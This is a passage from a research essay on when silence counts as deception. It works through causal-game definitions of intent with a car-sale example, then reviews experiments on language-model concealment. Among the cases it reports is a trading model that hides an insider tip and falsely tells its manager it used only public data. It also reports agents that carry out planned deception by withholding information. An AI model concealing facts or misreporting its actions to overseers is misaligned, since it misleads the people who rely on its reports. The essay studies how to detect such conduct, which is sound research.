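A Singapore court faced a related question in 2020, in *Quoine v B2C2*. Two trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the going rate after an error at Quoine, which ran the exchange. One side's programmer had set this extreme price nine months earlier, as a fallback for when market data was missing. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because one party had known of the other's mistake.

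The court asked whether the programmer, when writing the program, knew that anyone who accepted the price would be doing so by mistake, and designed the program to take advantage of that. Quoine could not establish this and lost the argument. The question concerned a kind of situation rather than a particular trader, just as the seller in the example above plans for mistaken buyers without knowing who they are. But the definitions of intent require less than the court did. They would be met if the programmer had foreseen that such mistakes were possible and set the price in order to profit from them.

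### When foresight is enough

Oblique intent requires near-certainty instead of purpose. In *R v Woollin*, the English case that jury directions are based on, the standard is "virtual certainty", and the defendant must have appreciated that certainty. Under a 1993 definition by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, the test is instead what would happen in the ordinary course of events *if the person's purpose succeeded*. Ashton's formal definition allows either version.

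The difference matters when a seller is unsure about the buyer. The seller with a train to catch has a fixed price and gains nothing from the buyer's mistake. If this seller thinks there is a 20% chance that the buyer is mistaken, that chance is the same before the seller leaves and given that the seller catches the train. It is well below any threshold close to certainty, so the seller does not obliquely intend the mistake. A court might still call the silence reckless. The Model Penal Code, on which many US states base their criminal law, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

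The result is the opposite for the haggler from the previous section. There, the seller intends only the buyer's ignorance of the fault, and the false belief is a side effect. Suppose one haggler in five has not heard of the fault, and every haggler who hasn't heard of it assumes that the gearbox is sound. The probability of a false belief is again only 20%. But if the seller's purpose succeeds and the haggler stays ignorant, the false belief is certain. The seller therefore obliquely intends it, much as the plane owner with the unreliable bomb obliquely intends the deaths.

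The result also depends on whether buyers are considered separately or together. If the seller who is always rushing for trains serves 20 buyers, each with a 20% chance of leaving mistaken, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 98.8%. At a threshold of 95%, this seller obliquely intends that *some* buyer leave mistaken, but does not obliquely intend that any particular buyer do so.

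Ashton's formal definition is also too broad because it does not require the agent to cause the side effect. Ashton notes that, under this definition, a plane owner who plants a bomb instead of going shopping obliquely intends not to go shopping. Similarly, if the seller knows that the buyer thinks Riga is the capital of Estonia, and the model has a variable for this belief, the seller obliquely intends that error by keeping quiet about the gearbox. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* gives an informal version that avoids this by requiring the action, or the action together with its intended result, to cause the side effect. The seller's silence does not cause the error about Estonia, because talking about the gearbox would not have corrected it.

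The legal scholar J. C. Smith proposed a further limit, that people do not obliquely intend a result they are acting to avoid. His example is a father who throws his child from a burning building, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the child will otherwise die. Similarly, a seller might say nothing about a car's faulty gearbox because a distrustful buyer would conclude that the engine was ruined too. Smith's limit applies if the result is described as the buyer being badly misinformed about the car, which the seller is trying to avoid, but not if it is described as the buyer being wrong about the gearbox.

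### The definition of deception in causal games

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's 2023 paper on causal games goes beyond intent and defines deception itself. Agent *S* deceives a target *T* about a proposition φ if:

1. *S* intends to bring about *T*'s decision;
2. *T* believes φ, and φ is false;
3. *S* does not believe φ.

Under the behavioural definition of belief, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it knows φ is true, and would have acted differently had it known φ was false. The test compares the original game with one in which the agent can observe whether φ is true. Philosophers often call this attitude *acceptance* and distinguish it from belief. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli argue that acceptance is what matters when agents have incentives to influence each other's behaviour.

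In the war game, the army defends whether it is strong or weak, and its opponent does not attack. Let φ be the proposition that the army is strong. If the opponent could observe the army's strength, it would attack a weak army but not a strong one. In the original game it never attacks, so it acts as though it knows φ, and it would have acted differently had it known that φ was false. By the test, the opponent believes φ, and this belief is false when the army is weak.

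The army intends the opponent's decision not to attack, which satisfies the first condition. It also satisfies the third, because it defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour does not depend on φ. A weak army therefore deceives its opponent. By the same reasoning, a strong army does not believe that it is strong. This does not matter in the war game, because a strong army's opponent has no false belief, but it is a problem in cases of silence.

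In the original car sale, φ is the proposition that the gearbox is sound. The buyer pays the asking price, as they would if they knew the gearbox was sound, and would have paid less if they knew it was failing. The buyer therefore believes φ, which is false. The seller intends the purchase at the asking price, and would keep quiet whether the gearbox was sound or failing. All three conditions hold, so the seller deceives the buyer, and the definition covers silence without a special clause for omissions.

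The test of belief works less well for buyers who are unsure. A haggler with no opinion about the gearbox might pay the asking price but would have bargained if they had known about the fault. The test counts this buyer as believing that the gearbox is sound. It therefore removes the distinction between ignorance and false belief, which was so important in the case of the haggler's seller.

The opposite problem arises when the buyer has a slight doubt. Suppose a buyer is 90% sure that the gearbox is sound and offers a price worth 9.7 to the seller. A buyer who knew it was sound would have offered the full asking price, so by the test this buyer does not believe it is sound, and the seller, who gains 2.7 by keeping quiet, has not deceived anyone. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli acknowledge that a yes-or-no notion of belief may be less precise than a continuous measure.

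### A false belief the seller had nothing to do with

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli explain the second condition by saying that the target "is in fact caused to have a false belief", but the condition requires only that the target have a false belief, whatever its cause.

Suppose a buyer will take a faultless car only at a discount. The discounted sale is worth 9 to the seller and no sale is worth 0, so the seller offers the discount. If the buyer were certain to purchase the car without it, the seller would refuse the discount and get 10. The seller therefore intends the purchase. The buyer wrongly thinks that residents of their street can get a parking permit, and would not buy the car otherwise. The seller has never heard of the street's parking rules and would have offered the same discount whatever they were.

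All three conditions hold: the seller intends the buyer's decision, the buyer has a false belief about parking permits, and the seller does not share that belief. So under the definition, the seller has deceived the buyer about permits by lowering the car's price.

Adding the missing requirement that the agent's decision cause the false belief works if the model has a separate variable for the belief, but fails if we infer the belief from the purchase alone. With a separate variable, the discount does not cause the belief, because the buyer would have been wrong about permits with or without it. But if we infer the belief from the purchase, the result changes. Without the discount, the buyer would have refused the car whether or not permits were available, so by the test the buyer would have had no belief about permits. The discount makes the buyer's decision depend on permits, and so wrongly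 counts as causing the belief.

An earlier paper offers a repair that does not need a variable for belief. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, build up to deception in three steps:

- An agent has an incentive to *influence* a target's decision if the decision would have been different had the agent followed some policy that was worse for itself.
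- It has an incentive to *signal* a fact if it has an incentive to influence the decision, but would have none if the target could observe the fact.
- It has an incentive to *deceive* the target about the fact if it has an incentive to signal it, and the target decides differently from how it would if it observed the fact.

Under the second step, the seller who offers the discount does not count as deceptive. If buyers could look up the parking rules, the discount would still win over those who could get a permit, so the seller has no incentive to signal anything about permits. The seller who hides the failing gearbox does count as deceptive, because silence about the gearbox would not affect the price if the buyer could see the fault.

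Suppose one seller both keeps quiet about the gearbox and offers a discount that the buyer needs. If the buyer could see the gearbox, the discount would still affect the buyer's decision. Under the 2022 paper's definition, the seller then has no incentive to signal the state of the gearbox, and so none to deceive the buyer about it. The paper acknowledges that its definition cannot separate the two kinds of influence when one agent has both. A seller could therefore avoid the charge of deception by offering a small discount.

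The 2022 definition also does not mention intent. In one of its examples, an AI system earns a reward for accurate predictions about a diamond in a vault. It reports the diamond's location in coordinates that its human operator cannot understand, so the operator has to guess whether the diamond is there. The AI gains nothing from this, but by the definition it has an incentive to deceive the operator. The seller rushing for a train is in the same position if the buyer will later decide whether to repair the gearbox. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli suggest using Halpern's account of intention to separate intentional deception from such side effects.

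### Silence that would have been the same either way

The third condition is meant to exclude honest mistakes. In an example from the 2023 paper, a tennis umpire who sees 99% of balls correctly calls a ball "in" when it was out. The player now has a false belief, but the umpire has not deceived the player, because the umpire believed the call. By the behavioural test, a fair umpire believed the call because they would have called the ball "out" had they known it was out. A biased umpire would have called it "in" regardless, so by the same test they did not believe it was in, even if they sincerely thought they saw it land inside the line.

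Silence is usually like the biased umpire's call, because a seller who keeps quiet about a fault behaves just like a seller who has no fault to mention. The test therefore reveals little about what a silent agent thinks. For this reason, the seller with a train to catch and the lawyer bound by confidentiality both meet the third condition, and they don't count as deceivers only because they fail the first.

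Even a seller who is unaware of the defect can meet all three conditions. Suppose the seller hears a rattle and sincerely thinks it is harmless, but expects that mentioning it would make the buyer suspect the gearbox and pay less. Silence is worth 10 to the seller and mentioning the rattle is worth 7, so the seller says nothing. The seller intends the purchase at the asking price, and the buyer falsely believes that the gearbox is sound when it is failing. Had the seller known this, silence would still have been worth more, and the seller would still have said nothing. By the test, the seller therefore does not believe that the gearbox is sound, and so deceives the buyer, even though the seller sincerely holds the same false belief.

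A seller who hears no rattle and has nothing to mention is less likely to count as deceptive. In that seller's model, silence doesn't affect the price, so the seller does not intend the purchase by keeping quiet. But the seller may intend the purchase by offering a discount, and would then meet the first condition in the same way as the seller who knew nothing about parking permits.

Testing the third condition requires evidence of the seller's belief other than the silence. That evidence could come from another decision whose best option depends on the gearbox. Suppose the seller can offer a guarantee that earns an extra 1 but costs 5 if the gearbox fails.

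| Seller | Expected payoff without the guarantee | With the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the rattle is harmless | 10 | 11 |
| Knows that the gearbox is failing | 10 | 6 |
| Declined a check, and thinks a fault has a one-in-four chance | 10 | 9.75 |

The first seller offers the guarantee and would not have done so if they had known the truth, so by the behavioural test they believe the gearbox is sound. The other two decline to offer it, so neither acts as though certain that the gearbox is sound.

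Whether the seller who declined the check counts as a deceiver depends on the definition. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli start from a definition by the philosopher Thomas Carson, which requires only that the deceiver *not believe* the falsehood. The traditional definition is stricter and requires the deceiver to believe that it is false. The seller meets only Carson's requirement.

In a similar but more dramatic case from the 2022 paper, an AI system that wants to prevent a nuclear launch can deliver or withhold an intelligence report it has not read. The report reveals whether another country is about to attack, and the human commander will launch only if an attack seems more likely than not. If the prior probability of an attack is below one half, the commander will not launch without the report, so the AI withholds it. By the 2022 definition, the AI has an incentive to deceive the commander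 about whether an attack is coming, which the AI itself does not know.

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli suggest that basing deception on honesty instead of truthfulness could exclude this case. An honest agent accurately signals what it believes, while a truthful agent accurately signals the facts. But they warn that a system could then meet a definition of honesty while deceiving others by manipulating its own beliefs. The seller who avoids a free check comes close to doing this. Carson's weaker requirement seems better for omissions, because the stricter one would reward people for not finding out the truth.

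### A repaired definition

The problems with the second and third conditions have a common source. The first condition requires an intention about the target's decision but does not connect it to the false belief. The repaired version below makes this connection. It combines parts of the published definitions, but none of the papers states it. An agent deceives someone about φ by staying silent if:

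1. by staying silent, the agent intends the other person to believe φ;
2. the other person does believe φ, φ is false, and the silence is an actual cause of that belief;
3. the agent does not believe φ, judging by evidence other than the silence.

The model now needs a variable for the belief, separate from the decision that follows from it. The first condition concerns the agent's own model, and the second concerns what really happened. Both are necessary because a seller may wrongly think a warning would have reached the buyer. The third condition excludes the seller who thought the rattle was harmless. That seller meets the first two conditions, having stayed silent to preserve a belief that turned out to be false.

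The table compares the 2023 definition with the repaired one. The last column also allows oblique intent in the first condition, provided the silence causes the side effect.

| Seller | 2023 definition | Repaired, direct intent only | Repaired, direct or oblique intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the fault from a cautious buyer | Deceives | Deceives | Deceives |
| Hides it from a haggler who assumes the gearbox is sound | Deceives | Does not | Deceives |
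| Hides it from an undecided haggler | Deceives | Does not | Does not |
| Offers a discount, unaware of the parking rules | Deceives | Does not | Does not |
| Thinks the rattle is harmless | Deceives | Does not | Does not |
| Knows the buyer is mistaken, but has a fixed price and a train to catch | Does not | Does not | Deceives |

A seller who thinks one buyer in five is mistaken deceives the mistaken buyers, and only them, if the price depends on their false belief. The seller doesn't need to know which buyers they are.

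The choice between the last two columns is harder. If only direct intent counts, a seller can profit from a haggler's false belief without deceiving the haggler. Counting oblique intent as well turns the rushed seller and the lawyer bound by confidentiality into deceivers. The law of deceit seems to favour this broader reading. According to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, the legal scholar Hoggard holds that oblique intent is enough for this tort, so the speaker need only know that the victim will almost certainly act on what they said. But the tort also requires a representation of fact, which protects most people who merely keep quiet. Without that requirement, almost anyone who knowingly leaves a mistake uncorrected would count as a deceiver under the broader reading, whatever their reason. Direct intent is therefore the better standard for silence, even though the haggler's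 seller then faces only the lesser charge of withholding information.

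## Testing AI systems for intent behind silence

We usually have to guess at a human seller's private payoffs and beliefs to judge why they kept quiet. An AI system's payoffs and beliefs are just as hard to see, but an experimenter can put the same system into the same sale many times, change one detail and compare what it does. Ward and colleagues base a second definition of intent on this kind of experiment, using only the agent's behaviour.

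### Guaranteeing an outcome and watching for a change

The behavioural definition describes an agent by its *policy oracle*, which gives the policy the agent would follow in the original model and under every possible intervention. An agent *behaviourally intends* an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would change its policy. As before, guaranteeing an outcome means holding a variable, in chosen settings, at the value it has under the agent's actual policy. No smaller selection of variables or settings may produce the change. The model needs no utilities, and it describes the real environment instead of the agent's beliefs.

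To test whether the car seller stayed silent in order to deceive, we would arrange for the buyer to stay mistaken about the gearbox whatever the seller says. If the seller now mentions the gearbox, the earlier silence was meant to keep the buyer mistaken. If the seller still says nothing, the aim of keeping the buyer mistaken does not fully explain the silence.

Theorem 14 in the same paper links this test to the 2024 definition used so far, which relies on payoffs. The two agree if the agent meets two assumptions:

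1. It is *robustly optimal*, meaning that under every intervention it follows a policy with the highest expected utility available.
2. It follows its policy instead of an alternative only if the policy is strictly better.

The car sale illustrates both halves of the proof. Suppose the seller switches to telling once the mistake is guaranteed. The guarantee doesn't change the value of silence, because it only fixes what silence would have produced anyway. An optimal seller who switches must therefore find telling at least as good as silence, which is what the 2024 definition requires. Conversely, suppose telling is at least as good as silence once the mistake is guaranteed. If telling is better, an optimal seller switches. If the two are equally good, optimality allows either choice, and the seller switches only because of the second assumption.

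### The agent that keeps quiet when nothing is at stake

In the basic car sale, the behavioural test's result depends on that second assumption. If the buyer is guaranteed to make the mistake, silence and telling are both worth 10 to the seller. A seller who keeps quiet when indifferent will not switch to telling, so the test finds no intent. But a seller who would switch has the same payoffs, and under the 2024 definition both sellers intend the mistake.

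Ties like this are normal for silence. If silence has several advantages and speaking has none, holding all those advantages fixed makes speaking only as good as silence. If the experimenter overlooked even a small effort of speaking, worth 0.01 to the seller, silence would still be better. A liar is easier to test because lying takes effort, so telling the truth is strictly better once the buyer's belief is guaranteed.

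In the appendix, Ward and colleagues explain the second assumption as meaning that the agent departs from a baseline policy only to get higher utility. For a silent agent, that baseline would have to be disclosure. A disclosure baseline may suit an assistant that volunteers whatever seems relevant unless it has a reason not to, but not a seller who answers only the questions buyers ask or a chatbot whose training favoured short replies.

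An experimenter can check whether an agent speaks when nothing is at stake by seeing if it mentions a fact that affects nobody's payoff. A sales assistant that mentions a worn floor mat but not a failing gearbox does speak in that case, so the test can be applied to it. If the assistant mentions neither, its failure to switch is inconclusive.

Another solution is to pay a small bonus for disclosure, as in the earlier comparison of the haggler and the cautious buyer. Any optimal seller then switches from silence to disclosure once the mistake is guaranteed. The bonus must be smaller than the gain from the mistake, or the seller would disclose the fault from the start.

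### CoinRun and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first applied the behavioural definition to existing experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to collect a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so by the test it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did not head for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin.

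The first result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason. Ward and colleagues concede that checking every set of outcomes is infeasible in practice. This seriously limits tests of silence, because an agent may have two reasons to keep quiet and do so if either one remains.

They also tested the definition on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that some outcome was guaranteed. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Because guaranteeing help changed the answer, GPT-4 had intended the user to get help, according to the definition. In another test, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting if the user had already said the word, but continued if the user had said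 "apple".

The definition worked less well in a third case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the extra sentence named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone to make it. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the extra sentence may have changed its goal by giving harmlessness more weight than helpfulness. In that case, the teaching may have been intentional.

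The same thing could easily happen in a test of silence. Telling a sales assistant that the buyer will go on believing the gearbox is sound also reminds the assistant about the gearbox. If it then mentions the fault, it may do so because of the reminder. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives grounds for expecting such effects, pointing out that changes in context easily alter a language model's beliefs and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

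A further problem is that replies can differ by chance. Ward and colleagues assume that a model has changed its policy if its replies differ in meaning, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. Shkolnikov asked two models yes-or-no questions about an equipment log they had been given. Where the sampling settings left a false answer possible, about one in five sampled answers was false. False answers occurred even when the model had assigned the true answer a higher probability. An experimenter should therefore compare how often a model discloses a fact in each condition rather than compare single replies.

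### A deception check for two small games

If the experimenter knows the payoffs, a program can test for intent directly. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, wrote such a program using the causal-game definition of deception. It takes an agent's policy and a reference policy, checks every setting of the game, and reports deception if any setting meets all the conditions of the definition.

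They tried it on two games. One was the war game described earlier, in which a weak army defends so that its opponent will think it is strong. In the other, a signaller sees a hidden number (0, 1 or 2) and reports a number to a target, who tries to guess the hidden one. The signaller normally gains when the target guesses correctly. In one round in ten, it gains more if the target guesses the next number up, with 0 following 2.

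Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways of training an honest agent. *Shielding* starts from a policy known to be safe and replaces it with a more profitable one only if the program finds no deception. *Path-specific objectives* remove the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's decision during training, so the signaller cannot learn to influence the target at all.

| Training method | War game | Guessing game |
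|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |
| Path-specific objectives | Best honest policy | Honest, but learns nothing useful |

The last method fails in the guessing game because the signaller can earn something only by influencing the target.

The games also differ in whether a tie arises. In the war game, the honest policy is strictly better once the opponent is certain not to attack. In the guessing game, the report itself doesn't affect the signaller's payoff, so if the target's guess is guaranteed, the signaller has no preference between a true report and a false one. The program can still find intent because it has the payoffs and can count a tie, but someone who saw only the signaller's behaviour might notice no change.

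Sahbane and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. Each game lasts one step, the target's policy is fixed, and checking every setting may be impossible in larger problems. The program also needs a list of payoffs, which a language model doesn't have.

### How recent studies score omission

Most studies of language models grade what the model wrote instead of testing how it responds to interventions. Most of the benchmarks that Shi and colleagues mark as covering omission also test fabrication, in settings such as negotiation or deliberate underperformance. AbstentionBench tests omission alone, which makes it the one exception in their tables to their statement that every benchmark tests fabrication. It checks whether models decline to answer questions that have no known answer, rest on a false premise or are otherwise unanswerable. A model that fails has left out its uncertainty,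 but it has no evident reason to mislead the user.

Graders define omission in different ways:

- *AI-LieDar* (2024) sorts replies into truthfulness, concealment, equivocation and falsification. Concealment includes leaving out material facts.
- *Machine Bullshit* (2025) asks an AI grader to look for *paltering*, which it defines as true statements that mislead because they intentionally omit key context.
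- *DECOR* (2026) splits the relevant information into separate facts, weights them by impact, and scores how the reply treats each fact from 0 to 1 on four dimensions, one of which covers omission.

The fact-by-fact method helps specify what a reply should have contained, but none of these gradings establishes why a fact is missing. A grader who applies the word "intentionally" to a finished reply has to infer the intention from the text.

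Some studies classify false statements as concealment. In an example from *When Agents Collude* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, trades on a confidential tip about a merger. In its private reasoning, it recommends "tactfully omitting any reference to insider information". It then tells its manager that it based its decisions solely on public data. The paper labels this concealment by omission, although the model's statement to its manager is false.

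*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines deception to include concealing facts, yet its test allows only "Yes" or "No" answers. The researchers gave 16 models lists of who can contact whom and asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. They counted a bias towards false "No" answers as concealment and a bias towards false "Yes" answers as fabrication. By this measure, OpenAI's o3-mini tended towards concealment. Shkolnikov objects that this imbalance in errors could come from limited ability, and that misleading the user about these chains does not benefit the model.

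Models often say nothing when they are free to do so. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers with one of two private types bargained with sellers, and a language model classified each of the buyers' messages. High-type buyers withheld their type 47.8% of the time and low-type buyers 46.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. High-type buyers posed as the other type 4.0% of the time, compared with 1.4% for low-type buyers. Withholding was far more common than pretence, but it did not vary with type as pretence did. Some of the buyers who withheld their type may have been guarding it, while others may just have had no reason to mention it.

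The user may also want the agent to withhold information. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains models to protect the person they act for. When a removal company asks for details of a move, the better reply describes the flat and its contents but omits the customer's $4,200 budget, so a high omission score would indicate success here.

The design of an experiment affects whether planned deception is carried out through lies or silence. *When Agents Lie* (2026) had three models play six games in which they wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, over 90% of the actions that departed from an announcement were already in the private plan. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, asked whether this pattern came from the models or from the experimental procedure. They let agents based on GPT-5.4 gather resources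 and talk freely, without mentioning deception in the prompts, and collected 6,000 observations, each of one agent in one round.

In 61% to 93% of the rounds with premeditated deception, the agents sent no deceptive messages and carried out their plans by withholding information. A method that grades only messages would miss the deception in these rounds. Competitive agents also withdrew from conversation and hoarded resources, so some of their silence may have come more from losing interest in talking than from trying to keep the others mistaken.

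### Private reasoning as evidence

A model's private reasoning can show that it had a fact in mind when it left the fact out. This helps rule out forgetfulness, but it does not establish a motive. In a customer-service task from *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), a user wanted to return some items and cancel others. An agent with a tool for private thinking recorded the relevant context but did not tell the user about a restriction on cancelling, and the user went ahead with the cancellation. Without the tool, the agent mentioned the restriction and the user chose not to cancel.

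Nothing in that case suggests that the silent agent wanted the user to be misinformed. The insider trader's private notes, by contrast, give a reason for leaving out the tip. If such notes are accurate, they are better evidence of intent than the omission alone.

A model's stated reasons may not be accurate, and those it gives afterwards are even less reliable. Shkolnikov told two models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When asked afterwards, the models still named options, and their answers were spread over all ten. Once an answer was in the conversation, the models gave explanations to fit it. An AI sales assistant might likewise invent a reason when asked why it never mentioned the gearbox.

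Researchers have also trained classifiers to detect concealment. *Seamless Deception* reports that these classifiers outperform human evaluators on smaller models but do not work reliably on new model designs or new topics. For now, they cannot replace an experiment that changes the model's situation.

### Changing what the listener knows

Testing for intent under the behavioural definition requires varying the listener's belief independently of what the model says, which most of the studies above do not do. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) comes closer. It gives the listener an explicit initial belief, which the speaker's statements then update, and it allows the speaker to omit facts. But only the speaker's statements change that belief, so the study does not show what the speaker would do if the listener's belief were already settled.

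Shkolnikov varied the listener's knowledge in a version of the insider-trading scenario. Each model played a trading system that had acted on a tip, and its manager asked whether it had received non-public information before the announcement. In some versions the manager already knew about the tip, and in others she knew only what the model reported. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the answer that concealed the tip, rather than sampling a reply.

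When the answer had no effect on profits, both models preferred concealment more if the manager did not already know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma 4 26B and 13 points for Qwen 3.6 27B. The effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. With positive framing it was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, but with negative framing it was only 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen.

This is the best evidence in these studies that a listener's knowledge can affect whether a model conceals something. It does not concern silence, though, because the model had to answer "Yes" or "No" and could conceal the tip only by denying it. The result also has more than one explanation, since the model may avoid a denial to a manager who knows the truth because it would be pointless or because it is certain to be caught. The sentence saying that the manager knows about the tip also mentions the tip again,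 which could itself make "Yes" more likely.

A follow-up experiment varied what records the manager had and whether she would read the report. An unread report cannot change her mind, so the unread condition resembles guaranteeing her false belief. In the first run, the models failed the checks on whether they had understood the conditions. In the second, they did not properly distinguish a partial record from the other two levels, so Shkolnikov could not show that the expected change in the manager's belief explained the original effect.

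Varying the model's incentives, as Shi and colleagues recommend, is not a simple substitute. When Shkolnikov gave the trading system the objective of maximising returns, this made both models conceal more. Concealment increased even when it would have lost the profits, although by less (3 points instead of 12 for Gemma, and 4 instead of 9 for Qwen). This comparison was exploratory, because the models did not reliably keep track of which answer would cost money. Still, it suggests that a prompt about profit may lead a model to act like a stereotypical trader, whether or not concealment is profitable.

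### A test with four conditions

The following test is an illustration that combines the behavioural definition with Shkolnikov's approach. An AI sales assistant knows about the gearbox, and the buyer has not asked about it. To avoid ties, disclosing the fault always earns a bonus of 1. The experimenter compares four conditions:

1. **Baseline.** The buyer thinks the car is sound and would believe a warning.
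2. **Already informed.** The buyer has read a mechanic's report and will pay the lower price.
3. **Mistaken regardless.** The buyer trusts a friend who says the gearbox is fine, and will not believe the assistant.
4. **Costless.** The assistant can disclose the fault without any of the usual effort.

The table gives the predictions for an optimal assistant with additive payoffs. "Gain" is how much the buyer's mistake is worth to the assistant, and "cost" is the assistant's cost of speaking.

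| Reason for silence | Baseline | Already informed | Mistaken regardless | Costless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the price (gain 3, cost 0) | Silent | Speaks | Speaks | Silent |
| Avoiding effort (gain 0, cost 5) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Speaks |
| Both, either one sufficient (gain 3, cost 5) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Both, neither one sufficient (gain 0.6, cost 0.6) | Silent | Speaks | Speaks | Speaks |
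| Never considers speaking | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The first two motives produce opposite patterns in the last three columns. But an assistant with two sufficient reasons for silence looks the same as one that never considers speaking. To separate them, the experimenter must combine the last two conditions, so that the buyer stays mistaken regardless *and* speaking takes no effort. The assistant with two reasons then has no reason to stay silent and discloses the fault for the bonus, while the one that never considers speaking still says nothing. This matches the formal definition, under which the mistake and the effort form a minimal set only together.

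Based on the payoffs alone, the assistant should behave the same way whether the buyer already knows the truth or will stay mistaken, so any difference in its behaviour suggests another motive. For example, an assistant that discloses the truth only to buyers who already know it may be trying to avoid being caught hiding something.

The third condition should change only how a warning affects the buyer's belief. The buyer can hear the warning and stubbornly reject it, so that the conversation is still awkward for the assistant. If the buyer never read the warning, the assistant would also be spared that conversation. An assistant that had stayed silent only to avoid awkwardness would then speak up, and would wrongly appear to have been protecting the price.

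Varying the bonus would give more information than a yes-or-no result. In the baseline, an optimal agent speaks once the bonus exceeds the gain plus the cost. If the buyer will stay mistaken whatever the agent says, it speaks once the bonus exceeds the cost alone. The difference between the two thresholds is therefore what the mistake is worth to the agent.

| Seller | Speaks in the baseline if the bonus exceeds | Speaks to a buyer who stays mistaken if it exceeds | Difference |
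|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 3, saves 1 in effort | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Shy, gains 0.01, saves 5 | 5.01 | 5 | 0.01 |
| Has a train to catch, worth 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

These thresholds are enough to calculate the share of a seller's reasons that comes from the mistake, without assuming anything about ties. They also distinguish the shy seller from the one who is mainly protecting the price, which the yes-or-no definitions could not do.

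With a real language model, the experimenter would measure changes in how often it discloses the fault. Scoring is fairly easy because there is only one fact to look for, but false denials need a separate category. Every condition should mention the gearbox equally often, so that the result cannot be explained by some prompts reminding the model of it more than others. The experimenter should also check that the model understands what the buyer believes and whether a warning could change that belief.

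The bonus will probably be the hardest part to get right, because Shkolnikov's models tracked payoffs poorly. It is also unclear whose payoff matters when a model plays a role. In another exploratory experiment, Shkolnikov set the fictional trader's profits against a score for the model itself, and both affected the model's answers. A bonus paid to a fictional salesperson might barely influence the model playing the part. A buyer whom no warning can persuade may also seem artificial to the model, and Shi and colleagues caution that tests may fail to reveal strategic deception if models can tell the tests from real use.
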